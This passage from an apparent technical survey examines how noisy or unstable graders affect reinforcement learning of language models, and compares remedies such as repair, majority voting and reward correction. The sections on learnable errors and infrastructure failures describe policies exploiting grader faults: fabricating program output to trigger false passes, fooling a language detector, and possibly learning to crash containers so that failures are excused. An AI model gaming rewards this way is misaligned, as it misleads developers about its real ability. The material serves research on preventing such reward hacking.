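The formulas for random errors predict that training slows down but keeps its direction, and most experiments support this. The loss of accuracy they report ranges from almost nothing to about 30 percentage points. In a typical experiment, researchers deliberately corrupt some of a reliable grader's verdicts, train a model on them, and then test the model with the uncorrupted grader. Experiments that draw new errors at every grading most closely imitate an unstable grader. Those that keep the same wrong verdict or wrong reference answer throughout training imitate a grader that is stable but wrong.

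### New errors at every grading

Plesner and colleagues compared several patterns of noise on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises with three unit tests each. They trained on 374 problems and validated on 90 others, using GRPO with clipping, no KL penalty, and groups of 16 attempts. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, and the software drew new flips every time a problem came up.

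The table shows how many percentage points the validation score changes when 10% of the results flip. The first figure compares the best checkpoints, and the second compares the final ones.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| One test result of one attempt | −4.6 / −3.2 | −3.0 / −2.0 |
| All test results of one attempt | −3.6 / −2.1 | −3.9 / −4.9 |
| One test, for the whole group | −0.7 / −0.3 | −1.4 / −1.5 |
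| All test results, for the whole group | −0.9 / −0.1 | −0.5 / +1.1 |

Flipping rewards for attempts separately lowered scores more than flipping them for the whole group, which fits the theory that whole-group flips preserve more of the contrast between good and bad attempts. But the first two rows come from only two runs per setting for Qwen and one for GLM. Scores also varied by about a point between runs without noise, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

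The researchers repeated only the whole-group pattern often enough to give useful intervals. They made 37 runs with Qwen3 8B and averaged two evaluations near the end of each:

| Whole-group flip rate | Change from clean training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The average loss stayed below one point at every tested rate up to 20%, although the intervals include larger losses, of up to 4.3 points at a rate of 5%. These results don't establish how much noise from an unstable grader training can tolerate. Timeouts and flaky tests usually affect attempts one at a time, and the evidence on that pattern in the first table is weaker. The injected flips also change results in both directions, whereas a crash usually turns a pass into a fail.

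At a flip rate of 40%, the chance that a single program passed all three tests fell from 81% to 76%, but the chance that at least one of 16 programs did so stayed at 89%. The policy became less consistent, but it could still solve as many problems when given 16 attempts. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, with two runs per setting.

An ordinary sampling setting affected scores more than moderate noise did. When Plesner and colleagues lowered top-p from 1 to 0.95, which stopped the model from picking the least likely tokens, the best clean scores fell by 7 points for Qwen and 9 for GLM.

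### Whether false passes cost more than false fails

Rad and colleagues varied the two kinds of error separately. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight, clipping and no KL penalty. They decided independently for each verdict whether to flip it. The results are averages over five runs on 594 validation problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of these problems at the first attempt.

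| FPR | FNR | J | Solved after training | Share of the clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | 8% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% | None |

The share of the clean gain that remained under noise roughly follows J. Training stopped while the scores were still rising, so the table can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

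At the same J of 0.3, false passes lowered the score by 1.4 points more than false fails did. The difficulty of the problems is a better explanation for this than the one the researchers give. Most attempts are wrong, so false passes add far more noise. If every problem had a success rate of 12.8%, the factor ρ from the previous section would be 0.52 with only false fails and 0.23 with only false passes. The researchers connect the 1.4-point difference to their result on how quickly the last errors disappear, but that result implies the opposite, because it predicts faster progress when there are no false fails.

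Another experiment supports the view that neither kind of error is always worse. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on sums of long decimal numbers, where success rises from about 20% to about 90% in clean training. They used each problem only once, so no error repeated. OLMo3-7B reached a final success rate of 93.5% with a perfect grader, 80.0% when the grader failed half of the correct answers, and 87.4% when it passed half of the wrong ones. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, false passes did slightly more harm than false fails. Its success rate was 85.6% with a perfect grader, 84.1% with false fails, and 82.2% with false passes. False fails can therefore hurt training even when a team expects its policy to solve most of a task set.

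The collapse at a J of −0.1 was much faster than the equation suggests, since a J so close to zero should make the policy worse only slowly. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing policy wrote longer responses and reached the length limit more often, which would lower the effective J further. The same effect could bring a grader's J from slightly above zero to below it.

### Why the reported losses differ so much

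Gupta and Joshi report side by side the results of three other studies, which appear to contradict one another. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean training. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose theory appeared in the previous section, flipped verdicts independently, which lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had given. This lowered the average score over five benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

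The type of noise explains much of the difference. A grader using Zhu and Kang's wrong references gives the same answer the same verdict every time, so it is perfectly stable. The references also match mistakes the policy already tends to make, so training rewards wrong answers that come up often. The experiment therefore shows the danger of persistent errors but provides little evidence about unstable graders. On inspection, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong references proved correct, because the original answer was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

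Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for all attempts at a question together, as in the mild whole-group pattern. Gupta and Joshi do not specify whether the same questions stayed flipped throughout training. If the same questions did stay flipped, training pushed the policy towards wrong answers on 40% of the questions, and what it learned from the other 60% outweighed this on the test.

El Mansouri and colleagues' setup was unfavorable to noisy runs in three ways. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so a run that learned more slowly had no time to catch up. They also used a KL penalty, so more steps would not necessarily close the gap. And they did not clip the updates, though clipping probably limits the damage from a single wrong verdict. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points.

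Differences between models in how much noise they tolerate remain unexplained. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped 30% of the questions, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that value. Noise may not be the only cause, because the same model's score in the MBPP experiments fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training even with a perfect grader. A model that trains unreliably on clean rewards may tolerate less noise, so the tolerance measured on Qwen is a poor guide to that of another model.

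### Noise that researchers add on purpose

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) try to improve training by adding a small random number, zero on average, to every reward before calculating the advantages. Averaged over several models and tasks, they report matching ordinary GRPO in about 10% of the training steps, and a 4% improvement when both methods train for a similar time. They argue that pass-or-fail rewards make the gradient vanish when every answer in a group gets the same verdict, and jump when a rare success appears.

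This method, called dithering, leaves the average gap between a pass and a fail at 1 because the added numbers average out to zero, while flipping shrinks the gap to J. If the added numbers are small, they also preserve the order within a mixed group, which a flipped verdict reverses. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a fail would practically never end up above a pass.

In uniform groups, however, dithering has an effect similar to that of a false verdict. Suppose all eight login patches are correct and each reward gets a small random addition. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which now comes only from the added noise, so the advantages have a typical size of 1 no matter how small the noise was. They average out to zero over many groups and contain no information about the patches. Wei and colleagues regard the resulting random updates as useful exploration.

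Their theoretical case is weaker than the reported results. They cite a theorem that training is slow when a reward function gives nearly the same reward to all of the policy's outputs. Adding random noise spreads the rewards out, but it doesn't help distinguish good outputs from bad ones. The experiments may still have found a real benefit, but it would have come from noise that was unrelated to the response and whose size the researchers chose. Nobody sets the size of an unstable grader's errors, and they may depend on the response's running time or length.

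A few runs with flipped verdicts, such as GLM4 9B with whole-group flips, also scored slightly higher than clean runs. Plesner and colleagues caution that these differences don't establish that noise helps.

### What a rising score proves

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on completely random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition too recent for the model to have seen in training.

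There are three competing explanations for the gains. Clipping may strengthen the model's existing habits, especially code-like reasoning. The model may also have seen the test problems before: given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Later work instead attributes the gains to the strength of the model, because the clipping effect seems too small and some models outside the Qwen family also gain. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

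A rising benchmark score does not prove that the grader works. A control run with random rewards shows how much of the rise would have happened anyway. In the MBPP experiments, reporting only the best checkpoint would have hidden a training failure. With whole-group flips at 50%, where the policy could still learn from the fixed penalty for a missing code block, the best checkpoints averaged 0.599, well above the untrained model's 0.487. By the end of training the average had fallen to 0.347, with large differences between runs.

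### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Random grading errors don't consistently reward any particular behavior, so the policy can't learn to exploit them. Egashira and colleagues used their arithmetic task to study graders that make the same mistake whenever a response has a particular property. They trained with DAPO for 500 steps, using 64 new problems per step and four attempts per problem. The table shows how often the trained models gave the right answer.

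| The grader's fault | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Fails correct answers that contain a common marker for displayed formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes every response that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes every response that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic false fails only delayed training, because the policy first learned to avoid the marker and then learned arithmetic as usual. In a more extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and still improved, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector. In both tests, the policy could answer correctly without the feature it had to avoid, so the results don't cover a grader that times out on long solutions when longer solutions are more accurate.

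The two trigger words had different effects because the policy behaved differently with each. When it used "Certainly", it started its response with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Soon nearly every response passed, so the advantages disappeared and learning plateaued. When it used "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and made up the program's output. The grader rewarded this every time, so the policy unlearned the arithmetic.

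To predict the outcome of other triggers, the researchers averaged the correct advantages of all responses that contain a given trigger. This average, which they called the conditional advantage, is positive if those responses are better than their groups and negative if they are worse. They then trained OLMo with about 60 three-word triggers. Phrases that were common at the start and had a negative value led to collapse. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial responses, and training with it ended at a success rate of 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar negative value but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial responses, and training ended at 89%. Phrases with a positive value usually led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first.

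The grader's initial error rate poorly predicted how good the trained policy would be. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted near-correct answers on only one side of the true value with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but the policy trained with it ended up worse. The main results held across three random seeds and in a shorter run of a 32-billion-parameter model.

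In the experiment closest to an unstable grader, Egashira and colleagues made the false passes random. When "python" earned a false pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's success rate fell at first, began to recover after about 100 steps and ended below the clean result. At 50%, the policy did not exploit the trigger, and training was almost as good as with a perfect grader. They report the 50% result only for "python". For "Certainly" and near-correct answers, they report only that training improved as false passes became less frequent.

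Average rewards may explain both results. A policy that solves about 90% of the sums earns about 0.9 on average by solving them, while a made-up program that passes half the time earns 0.5. If the program passes 80% of the time, the two averages are close, and if it always passes, it earns more than solving the sums. "Certainly" doesn't compete with correct arithmetic in this way, because a response can contain both. If the word earns a false pass half the time, a wrong response that contains it earns 0.5 on average and a correct one earns 1, so the policy still has a reason to be correct.

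A half-working trigger would be more dangerous on a task the policy rarely solves, but the arithmetic task was too easy to test this. It also follows that stabilizing a grader can make training worse, if a false pass that used to occur half the time then occurs every time.

The policy must also be able to find the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect on it. In another test, the grader passed every response within a certain length range. Most ranges only delayed training, but the policy exploited ranges near the length its responses would have settled at without the fault.

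### Flaws that researchers did not inject

In a few experiments, the errors came from the grader itself. Instead of running MBPP tests, Plesner and colleagues had a model judge predict whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of the passing results, so a low rate of false fails did not prevent the decline with the smaller judge. Each judge was used in only one run, and both ran at temperature 0, so their errors were probably mostly repeatable.

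Incomplete test suites did much less harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which trained models from three families on tests that let some faulty programs through. The share of false passes stayed flat in two families and fell slightly in the third. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on a stricter test barely changed. No single trick comparable to the word "python" seems to have worked across all the tasks. However, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and the average doesn't show that these were concentrated on particular tasks.

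### The missing experiment on long tasks

None of these runs used an accidentally unstable grader, such as a test suite that sometimes times out. Most trained models of at most 9 billion parameters to write short programs or solve math problems. The wider literature has similar limits. Of the 46 studies that train a policy in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 use a Qwen model, and none trains an agent on long tasks with tools.

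Losses may be larger on long tasks. Success rates are often low at first, which makes false passes more harmful, and long attempts are more likely to hit a time limit, so the errors may not be random. But losses could be smaller if, as with the leaky test suites, no simple trick works on every task. No experiment has measured which effect is larger.

The direct test would be to train the same policy with the unstable grader and with a repaired one, then evaluate both results with the repaired one. Training results vary by chance, so this would take many runs. In the MBPP experiments, scores late in training had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points between clean runs. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point loss would require eight or nine runs with each grader. Each run took about 64 hours on a high-end processor, so the comparison would need over 1,000 processor-hours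 even for short Python exercises.

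## Choosing a remedy: repair, repeat, correct or drop

Repair comes first because it is the only remedy that removes the cause. Many repairs change only a setting or a few lines of a test, whereas measuring how much an unstable grader harms training can take over 1,000 processor-hours. The other remedies, in the order to try them, are not penalizing infrastructure failures, grading each trajectory several times, correcting the update for the grader's error rates, and dropping the task.

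### Repairing the grader

Each common repair has a typical way of falling short:

| Repair | Cost | What it leaves unfixed | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin software versions and the container image | Occasional updates | Outside services that change | Verdicts shift on a certain date |
| Fix the random seeds | One setting | Tests that are wrong under the chosen seed | Verdicts differ under another seed |
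| Start every grading with a new container and database | Start-up time | Race conditions within a test | Verdicts still change in new containers |
| Replay recorded network responses | Recording and storage | Requests missing from the recording | The reference solution passes but other correct patches fail |
| Raise memory and time limits | Fewer gradings at once | Programs that never finish | Failures move to the new limit |
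| Split a vague criterion into yes-or-no items | Writing time and more judge calls | Items that still need judgment | One item keeps changing |

Network calls often need two of these repairs together. Li and colleagues gave their programming tasks a fixed mirror of the software packages and a layer that replays recorded web responses. A recording covers only the requests made while recording, so a team should record runs of the policy's own patches as well as the reference solution.

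Splitting a criterion can backfire when every item must pass. Suppose a judge fails good code on a vague quality criterion 10% of the time. If the criterion is split into five precise items, and the judge fails good code on each one 2% of the time, independently, good code would still fail 9.6% of the time. The split helps only if the new items are much more stable than the old criterion, or if ordinary code can check some of them.

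A repaired grader needs testing too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference patch. After a repair, the team should re-grade the reference solution, a few known wrong solutions and the trajectories that used to get different verdicts when graded again.

When there are too many faulty graders to fix them all, it helps to rank them. Gupta and Joshi report that, for leaky test suites, an audit of 16 samples per task predicted which suites would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst removed about half of the undeserved reward. Those errors were mostly persistent, but ranking by disagreement rate would serve the same purpose for unstable graders.

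### Excusing infrastructure failures

If a container fails to start, a reward of 0 penalizes the policy for a failure it didn't cause. The training system can instead mask the trajectory, leaving it out of both the group's average and the update, or retry the step that failed. If the failure happened during grading, the system should repeat only the grading, because the policy's finished work is still in the stored state.

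Masking trajectories that crash the container gives the policy a way to avoid penalties. In the login group with two correct patches out of eight, a failing trajectory has an advantage of −0.58, while a masked one has no effect on the update. Training can therefore make crashes more common. More crashes would also raise the measured pass rate, because masked attempts aren't counted. If a policy passes 20% of its attempts and crashes the container in half of the others, it passes 33% of the attempts that count.

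Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, use a rule that closes this loophole. Their benchmark has agents repair storage clusters, databases and networks with full administrator rights, so an agent can easily disable the machines it is working on. The rule depends on when the agent gets control:

| Event | Treatment |
|---|---|
| The machines, environment or agent software fail to start | New attempt, no score |
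| The agent runs out of time or exits abnormally | The grader checks the state it left behind |
| The agent cuts off another machine or disables a network interface | The checks that this breaks count as failed |
| The environment is too damaged for the grader to run | Recorded separately and counted as 0 |

This rule does not require working out whether the agent meant to cause the damage. In one task, some agents fixed mismatched security keys but made another machine unreachable. The grader gave them credit for the keys but failed them on the check that retrieves data through that machine.

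The drawback is that a genuine outage after the agent starts also counts against the agent. A benchmark can accept a few such zeros, but frequent outages during a training run would produce many false negatives. A training system can check for outages by grading the reference solution on the same machine at the same time. If the reference also fails, the infrastructure is probably at fault, and the system can grade the trajectory again later. If the reference passes and the trajectory crashes the grader three times in a row, the trajectory should get 0.

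When a failure happens during the attempt, the trajectory should be excused only on evidence the policy can't influence, such as the host machine's log or simultaneous failures on unrelated tasks. If the share of excused trajectories rises during training, especially on a few tasks, the policy may be learning to cause the failures.

### Taking a majority vote

If a trajectory still gets changing verdicts, the system can grade it an odd number of times and use the majority. With a minority rate of p, the rarer verdict wins a vote of three with this probability:

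P(rarer verdict wins) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways to get the rarer verdict exactly twice, and the second covers getting it every time. Longer votes work the same way:

| Minority rate | 1 grading | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| 45% | 45% | 43% | 41% | 38% |
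| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting therefore works well when a grader rarely changes its verdict on a trajectory, but it doesn't help when both verdicts are equally likely. In the earlier example with a 4% disagreement rate, three votes would nearly eliminate the problem if every trajectory had a minority rate of 2%. If the disagreement came instead from 8% of the trajectories, each with evenly split verdicts, half of those would still get the wrong verdict after any number of votes.

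Voting also cannot correct a persistent error, and it makes the wrong verdict more likely when that is the judge's usual one. A judge that passes a faulty patch in seven gradings out of ten passes it 78% of the time with three votes and 84% with five.

The table assumes that the gradings are independent. If all three run during the same outage, they all fail and the vote doesn't help, so they should run at different times or on different machines.

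Using several different judges doesn't guarantee independent verdicts either. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. One method of combining correlated judges beat majority voting on most benchmarks. In another study, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study used the combined verdicts to train a policy.

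A majority vote of three rarely needs the third grading, because two matching verdicts decide it. The expected number of gradings is 2 plus the rate at which the first two verdicts disagree, or 2.04 at a rate of 4%. The system can save more gradings by voting only on trajectories that are likely to be unstable, such as those with a judge's score near the cutoff or a running time near the limit. It should select them by how close they are to the cutoff or limit, regardless of whether they first passed or failed.

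### Voting or averaging

The system can also use the share of passes as a fractional reward, so that two passes in three gradings earn 0.67. The expected reward is still the pass probability q, as with one grading, but the reward varies less. A vote, by contrast, moves the expected reward towards 0 or 1.

| Three gradings of a correct trajectory | Average of the verdicts | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
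| Expected reward at q = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Variance at q = 0.9 (0.09 with one grading) | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Expected reward at q = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance at q = 0.5 (0.25 with one grading) | 0.083 | 0.25 |

Averaging is therefore better for coin flips, and voting is better for rare flips. But standard GRPO undoes most of the benefit of averaging because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight login patches are correct and one fails one of its three gradings. Its reward is 0.67 and the others get 1. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the patch's distance from the group's mean, so the patch still gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had failed all three gradings.

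Averaging also makes these false contrasts more common. If every correct patch has an FNR of 5%, grading each patch once gives unequal rewards in 34% of groups of eight correct patches. Averaging three gradings per patch raises that share to 71%, because one failure among the 24 gradings is enough to make the rewards unequal. Taking a majority vote of the three gradings lowers it to 6%. Voting is therefore the better choice with standard GRPO, while averaging is a good choice if the training method only subtracts the group's mean.

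The two methods also differ when flips depend on a trait of the solution. In the earlier example, correct long solutions passed 80% of the time and correct short ones 98%. Averaging preserves this gap of 18 percentage points. Three votes reduce it to 10 points and five votes to 6, because voting raises the pass rate of long solutions more.

### Retrying only the failures

Many systems rerun a failed grading and accept the trajectory if the second run passes. This is reasonable when the instability can only turn passes into fails, as when the test runner crashes. If the grader also passes wrong solutions at random, each retry gives a wrong solution another chance to pass.

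Suppose every incorrect trajectory has a 5% chance of passing each time and every correct one a 10% chance of failing. With one retry, a correct trajectory fails only if both gradings fail, so the FNR drops to 0.1², or 1%. An incorrect trajectory passes if either grading passes, so the FPR rises to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. On a task that the policy solves 5% of the time, the options compare as follows:

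| Rule | Gradings per trajectory | FPR | FNR | J | True passes among all passes | Trajectories needed, compared with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade once | 1.0 | 5% | 10% | 0.85 | 49% | 2.4 times |
| Retry a fail once | 1.9 | 9.75% | 1% | 0.89 | 35% | 3.2 times |
| Confirm a pass once | 1.1 | 0.25% | 19% | 0.81 | 94% | 1.3 times |
| Majority of three | 2.1 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 0.96 | 88% | 1.2 times |

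Retrying the failures improves J but makes the training signal worse, because most trajectories on this task are wrong and they receive most of the extra passes. The majority vote needs only slightly more grading and is far better. Re-grading the passes and requiring both gradings to pass has the lowest J. Compared with a single grading, though, it gives a much cleaner signal for about 9% more grading.

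On a task that the policy solves 95% of the time, the effects of retrying failures and confirming passes reverse. Retrying reduces the number of trajectories needed from 3.6 to 1.4 times that of a perfect grader, while confirming raises it to 5.7 times. The majority vote reduces it to 1.6 times, so the vote is the only one of the three remedies that helps at both levels of difficulty.

Confirming only passes can also worsen a grader's bias when flips depend on a trait such as length. Here it would widen the gap in pass rates between correct long and short solutions from 18 points to 32. Retrying only failures can reward unreliable solutions. If a login patch contains a race condition and works half the time, one retry raises its pass rate from 50% to 75%, which gives the policy less reason to write code that always works. A majority vote leaves the rate at 50%.

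### More gradings or more trajectories

Extra computing can go towards grading each trajectory more often or towards producing more trajectories. Let a be the cost of one attempt, g the cost of one grading and n the average number of gradings per trajectory. The cost of reaching a given precision is proportional to:

(a + n · g) / ρ²

An imperfect grader requires 1/ρ² times as many trajectories as a perfect one. With the error rates above and a success rate of 50%, this factor is 1.38 for a single grading and 1.07 for a vote of three. Voting is therefore cheaper if generating a trajectory costs more than about three gradings.

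The threshold depends on the noise and the difficulty. If FPR and FNR are both 2% and the policy solves the task half the time, voting is worthwhile only when an attempt takes at least about 12 times as much compute as a grading. With the original error rates and a success rate of 5%, voting beats single grading unless a grading takes roughly 30 times as much compute as an attempt. On the same hard task, confirming the passes takes even less compute than voting unless an attempt takes more than about seven times as much compute as a grading.

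For agents on long tasks, voting is usually a better use of money than running more trajectories. An attempt may occupy a large model for ten minutes, whereas grading took Ding and colleagues an average of 21 seconds on ordinary processors. For short mathematics answers with an expensive judge, more trajectories are often better, although they don't remove the judge's bias towards a trait.

### Correcting the update

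If the error rates are known, it is possible to adjust the rewards without grading anything again. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two corrections for errors that depend only on whether the trajectory is correct. The backward correction starts from the formula for the expected verdict, E[r | c] = FPR + J · c, and solves it for correctness:

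r̂ = (r − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 10%, a pass is worth 1.118 and a fail −0.059. A correct trajectory passes 90% of the time, so it earns 0.9 × 1.118 − 0.1 × 0.059, or 1 on average. An incorrect one earns 0.05 × 1.118 − 0.95 × 0.059, or 0 on average. A perfect grader would give the same averages, but a single false pass still earns 1.118. Dividing by J makes the rewards large when J is small. At a J of 0.2, a pass and a fail differ by 5.

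The forward correction needs only the FNR. Instead of estimating correctness, it multiplies each trajectory's gradient by a weight:

w = FNR for a pass, and w = FNR − 1 for a fail

For a correct trajectory, the average weight is (1 − FNR) · FNR + FNR · (FNR − 1), which is 0. For an incorrect one, it is FPR · FNR + (1 − FPR) · (FNR − 1), which is −J. The expected update therefore penalizes only incorrect trajectories. The update has the same direction as rewarding correct ones, because trajectory probabilities sum to 1 and lowering some raises the rest.

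Standard GRPO cancels both corrections when it normalizes rewards within a group. Each correction multiplies the verdict by a positive number, adds a constant, or both. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. In a group with two passes and six fails, the backward-corrected rewards of 1.118 and −0.059 give the same advantages as the uncorrected ones, +1.73 and −0.58.

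Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly as advantages. For the backward correction, they subtract the mean of the other trajectories in the group, and any scaling factor must be fixed or change slowly. For the forward correction, they subtract nothing, because subtracting the group's mean would bring back the ordinary advantage.

### What a correction can and can't add

If every task has the same error rates, neither correction makes a verdict more informative. Dividing by J enlarges the signal and the random error equally, so it acts much like a higher learning rate. The correction is more useful when J differs between tasks, because it restores the weight of tasks with noisy graders. It is also more useful when a KL penalty is weighed against the reward. In the earlier example with a strong penalty, restoring the full signal would raise the final success rate from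 58% to 68%.

The forward weight is the verdict minus the constant 1 − FNR, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected policy gradient. It does change how training uses individual groups. Standard GRPO gives zero weight to every trajectory in a group where all eight fail, whereas the forward correction with an FNR of 10% gives each of them a weight of −0.9. Part of any improvement may therefore come from using groups with identical verdicts rather than from knowing the FNR.

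An experiment by Cai and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a true FPR of 10% and a true FNR of 20%, but gave the algorithm wrong estimates. The forward correction performed about equally well with FNR estimates from 10% to 30%. The backward correction was not hurt by estimates that were too low, but it got worse when they were too high, because the divisor became too small. A run with an arbitrary constant in place of the FNR estimate would show how much the estimate contributes.

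### Results with synthetic and real graders

With those error rates, Cai and colleagues compared clean, noisy and corrected training on Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models trained with either correction averaged higher scores on six mathematics benchmarks than models from noisy training, and came close to models from clean training.

The corrections also prevented damage outside mathematics. Uncorrected noisy training reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of school science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%, while the corrected runs stayed at about 74%. This drop is surprisingly large for a J of 0.7, which should only slow learning. The uncorrected run may have been unstable for other reasons, and the way the corrections change the advantages may have helped with those too.

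In a harder test, the FNR was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, while the FPR was 20% for all of them. Uncorrected training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the backward correction, the score rose to 31.2%, and with the forward correction, to 31.9%. A hash of the problem and the response decided each flip, so identical responses to a problem always got the same verdict, but a small change to the text could change it.

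For the test with a real grader, a rule-based answer checker provided the rewards. To estimate its FNR, the researchers sent 10% of its rejections to TinyV, a small model judge. If TinyV overturns 5 of 62 such appeals, about 50 correct answers were probably among all 620 rejections. With 400 answers accepted, the estimated FNR is 50/450, or 11%. The calculation assumes that the checker accepts no wrong answers and that TinyV makes no mistakes. Average scores on the six benchmarks were:

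| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Model judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
| Checker with appeals and forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

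The forward correction with appeals gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker. The gain was less consistent when the models had eight tries at each problem, and two of the four models scored slightly lower than with the plain checker. The correction needed few extra calls to TinyV, about 8,300 for the smaller Qwen model.

Appeals without the correction lowered the score for three of the four models. This conflicts with a result Gupta and Joshi report from the work that introduced TinyV, where using TinyV to review rejections added 2.6 to 2.8 points and took 6% more time per training step. A second grader accepts some correct answers that the first rejected, but it also passes some wrong ones, so the benefit may depend on which is more common on a given set of tasks.

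El Mansouri and colleagues corrected for the errors of learned reward models in GRPO and in a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation. They report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. According to Gupta and Joshi, El Mansouri's group estimated the error rates from a set of labeled answers. The largest gain is close to the 6 points that restoring clipping added in another of their tests, so a team should check its clipping before estimating error rates.

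### When errors depend on the content

Both corrections assume that all correct trajectories are equally likely to fail and all incorrect ones equally likely to pass. Cai and colleagues show what remains when this is false:

E[w · G | c] = E[w | c] · E[G | c] + Cov(w, G | c)

G is the gradient that makes a trajectory more likely. The covariance is the part the correction can't remove, and it is nonzero whenever the errors are related to something the policy can change, such as length or style.

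A correction can increase the bias, as in the example with time limits. With an overall FNR of 11% and no false passes, the backward correction divides every reward by 0.89. Correct long solutions then earn 0.90 on average and correct short ones 1.10, so the gap between them grows from 0.18 to 0.20.

Gupta and Joshi add that the forward correction failed on wrong reference answers that matched the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction on false passes that a policy can learn to trigger. If the corrected reward rises while accuracy on a small set of carefully checked trajectories stays flat or falls, that is a sign of trouble.

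Replacing a faulty grader with a trusted but expensive one on some training steps can limit the damage from learnable errors. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed when a perfect grader was used on every tenth step. Preventing a collapse required a perfect grader on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

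### Dropping a task

A task should go into quarantine, out of the training set until somebody repairs it, if its reference solution fails, if its J is zero or negative, or if its flips follow a trait that the policy can change and no repair has worked. It should also go there if its minority rates stay above roughly 30%, because even five votes then leave many wrong verdicts. Quarantine is better than deletion because the team can re-grade the stored trajectories after a repair and return the task to training.

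Dropping unstable tasks takes little compute but changes what the policy learns. Tests of networking, concurrent code and large systems are more often unstable, so a filter removes a larger share of them than of simple tasks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks involve networking or concurrency, and half of those are unstable, compared with 2% of the other 900. Dropping every unstable task removes 50 networking and concurrency tasks and 18 others. That is only 6.8% of the total, the same share that Li and colleagues discarded from SWE-Gym, but it reduces networking and concurrency from 10% of the tasks to 5.4%.

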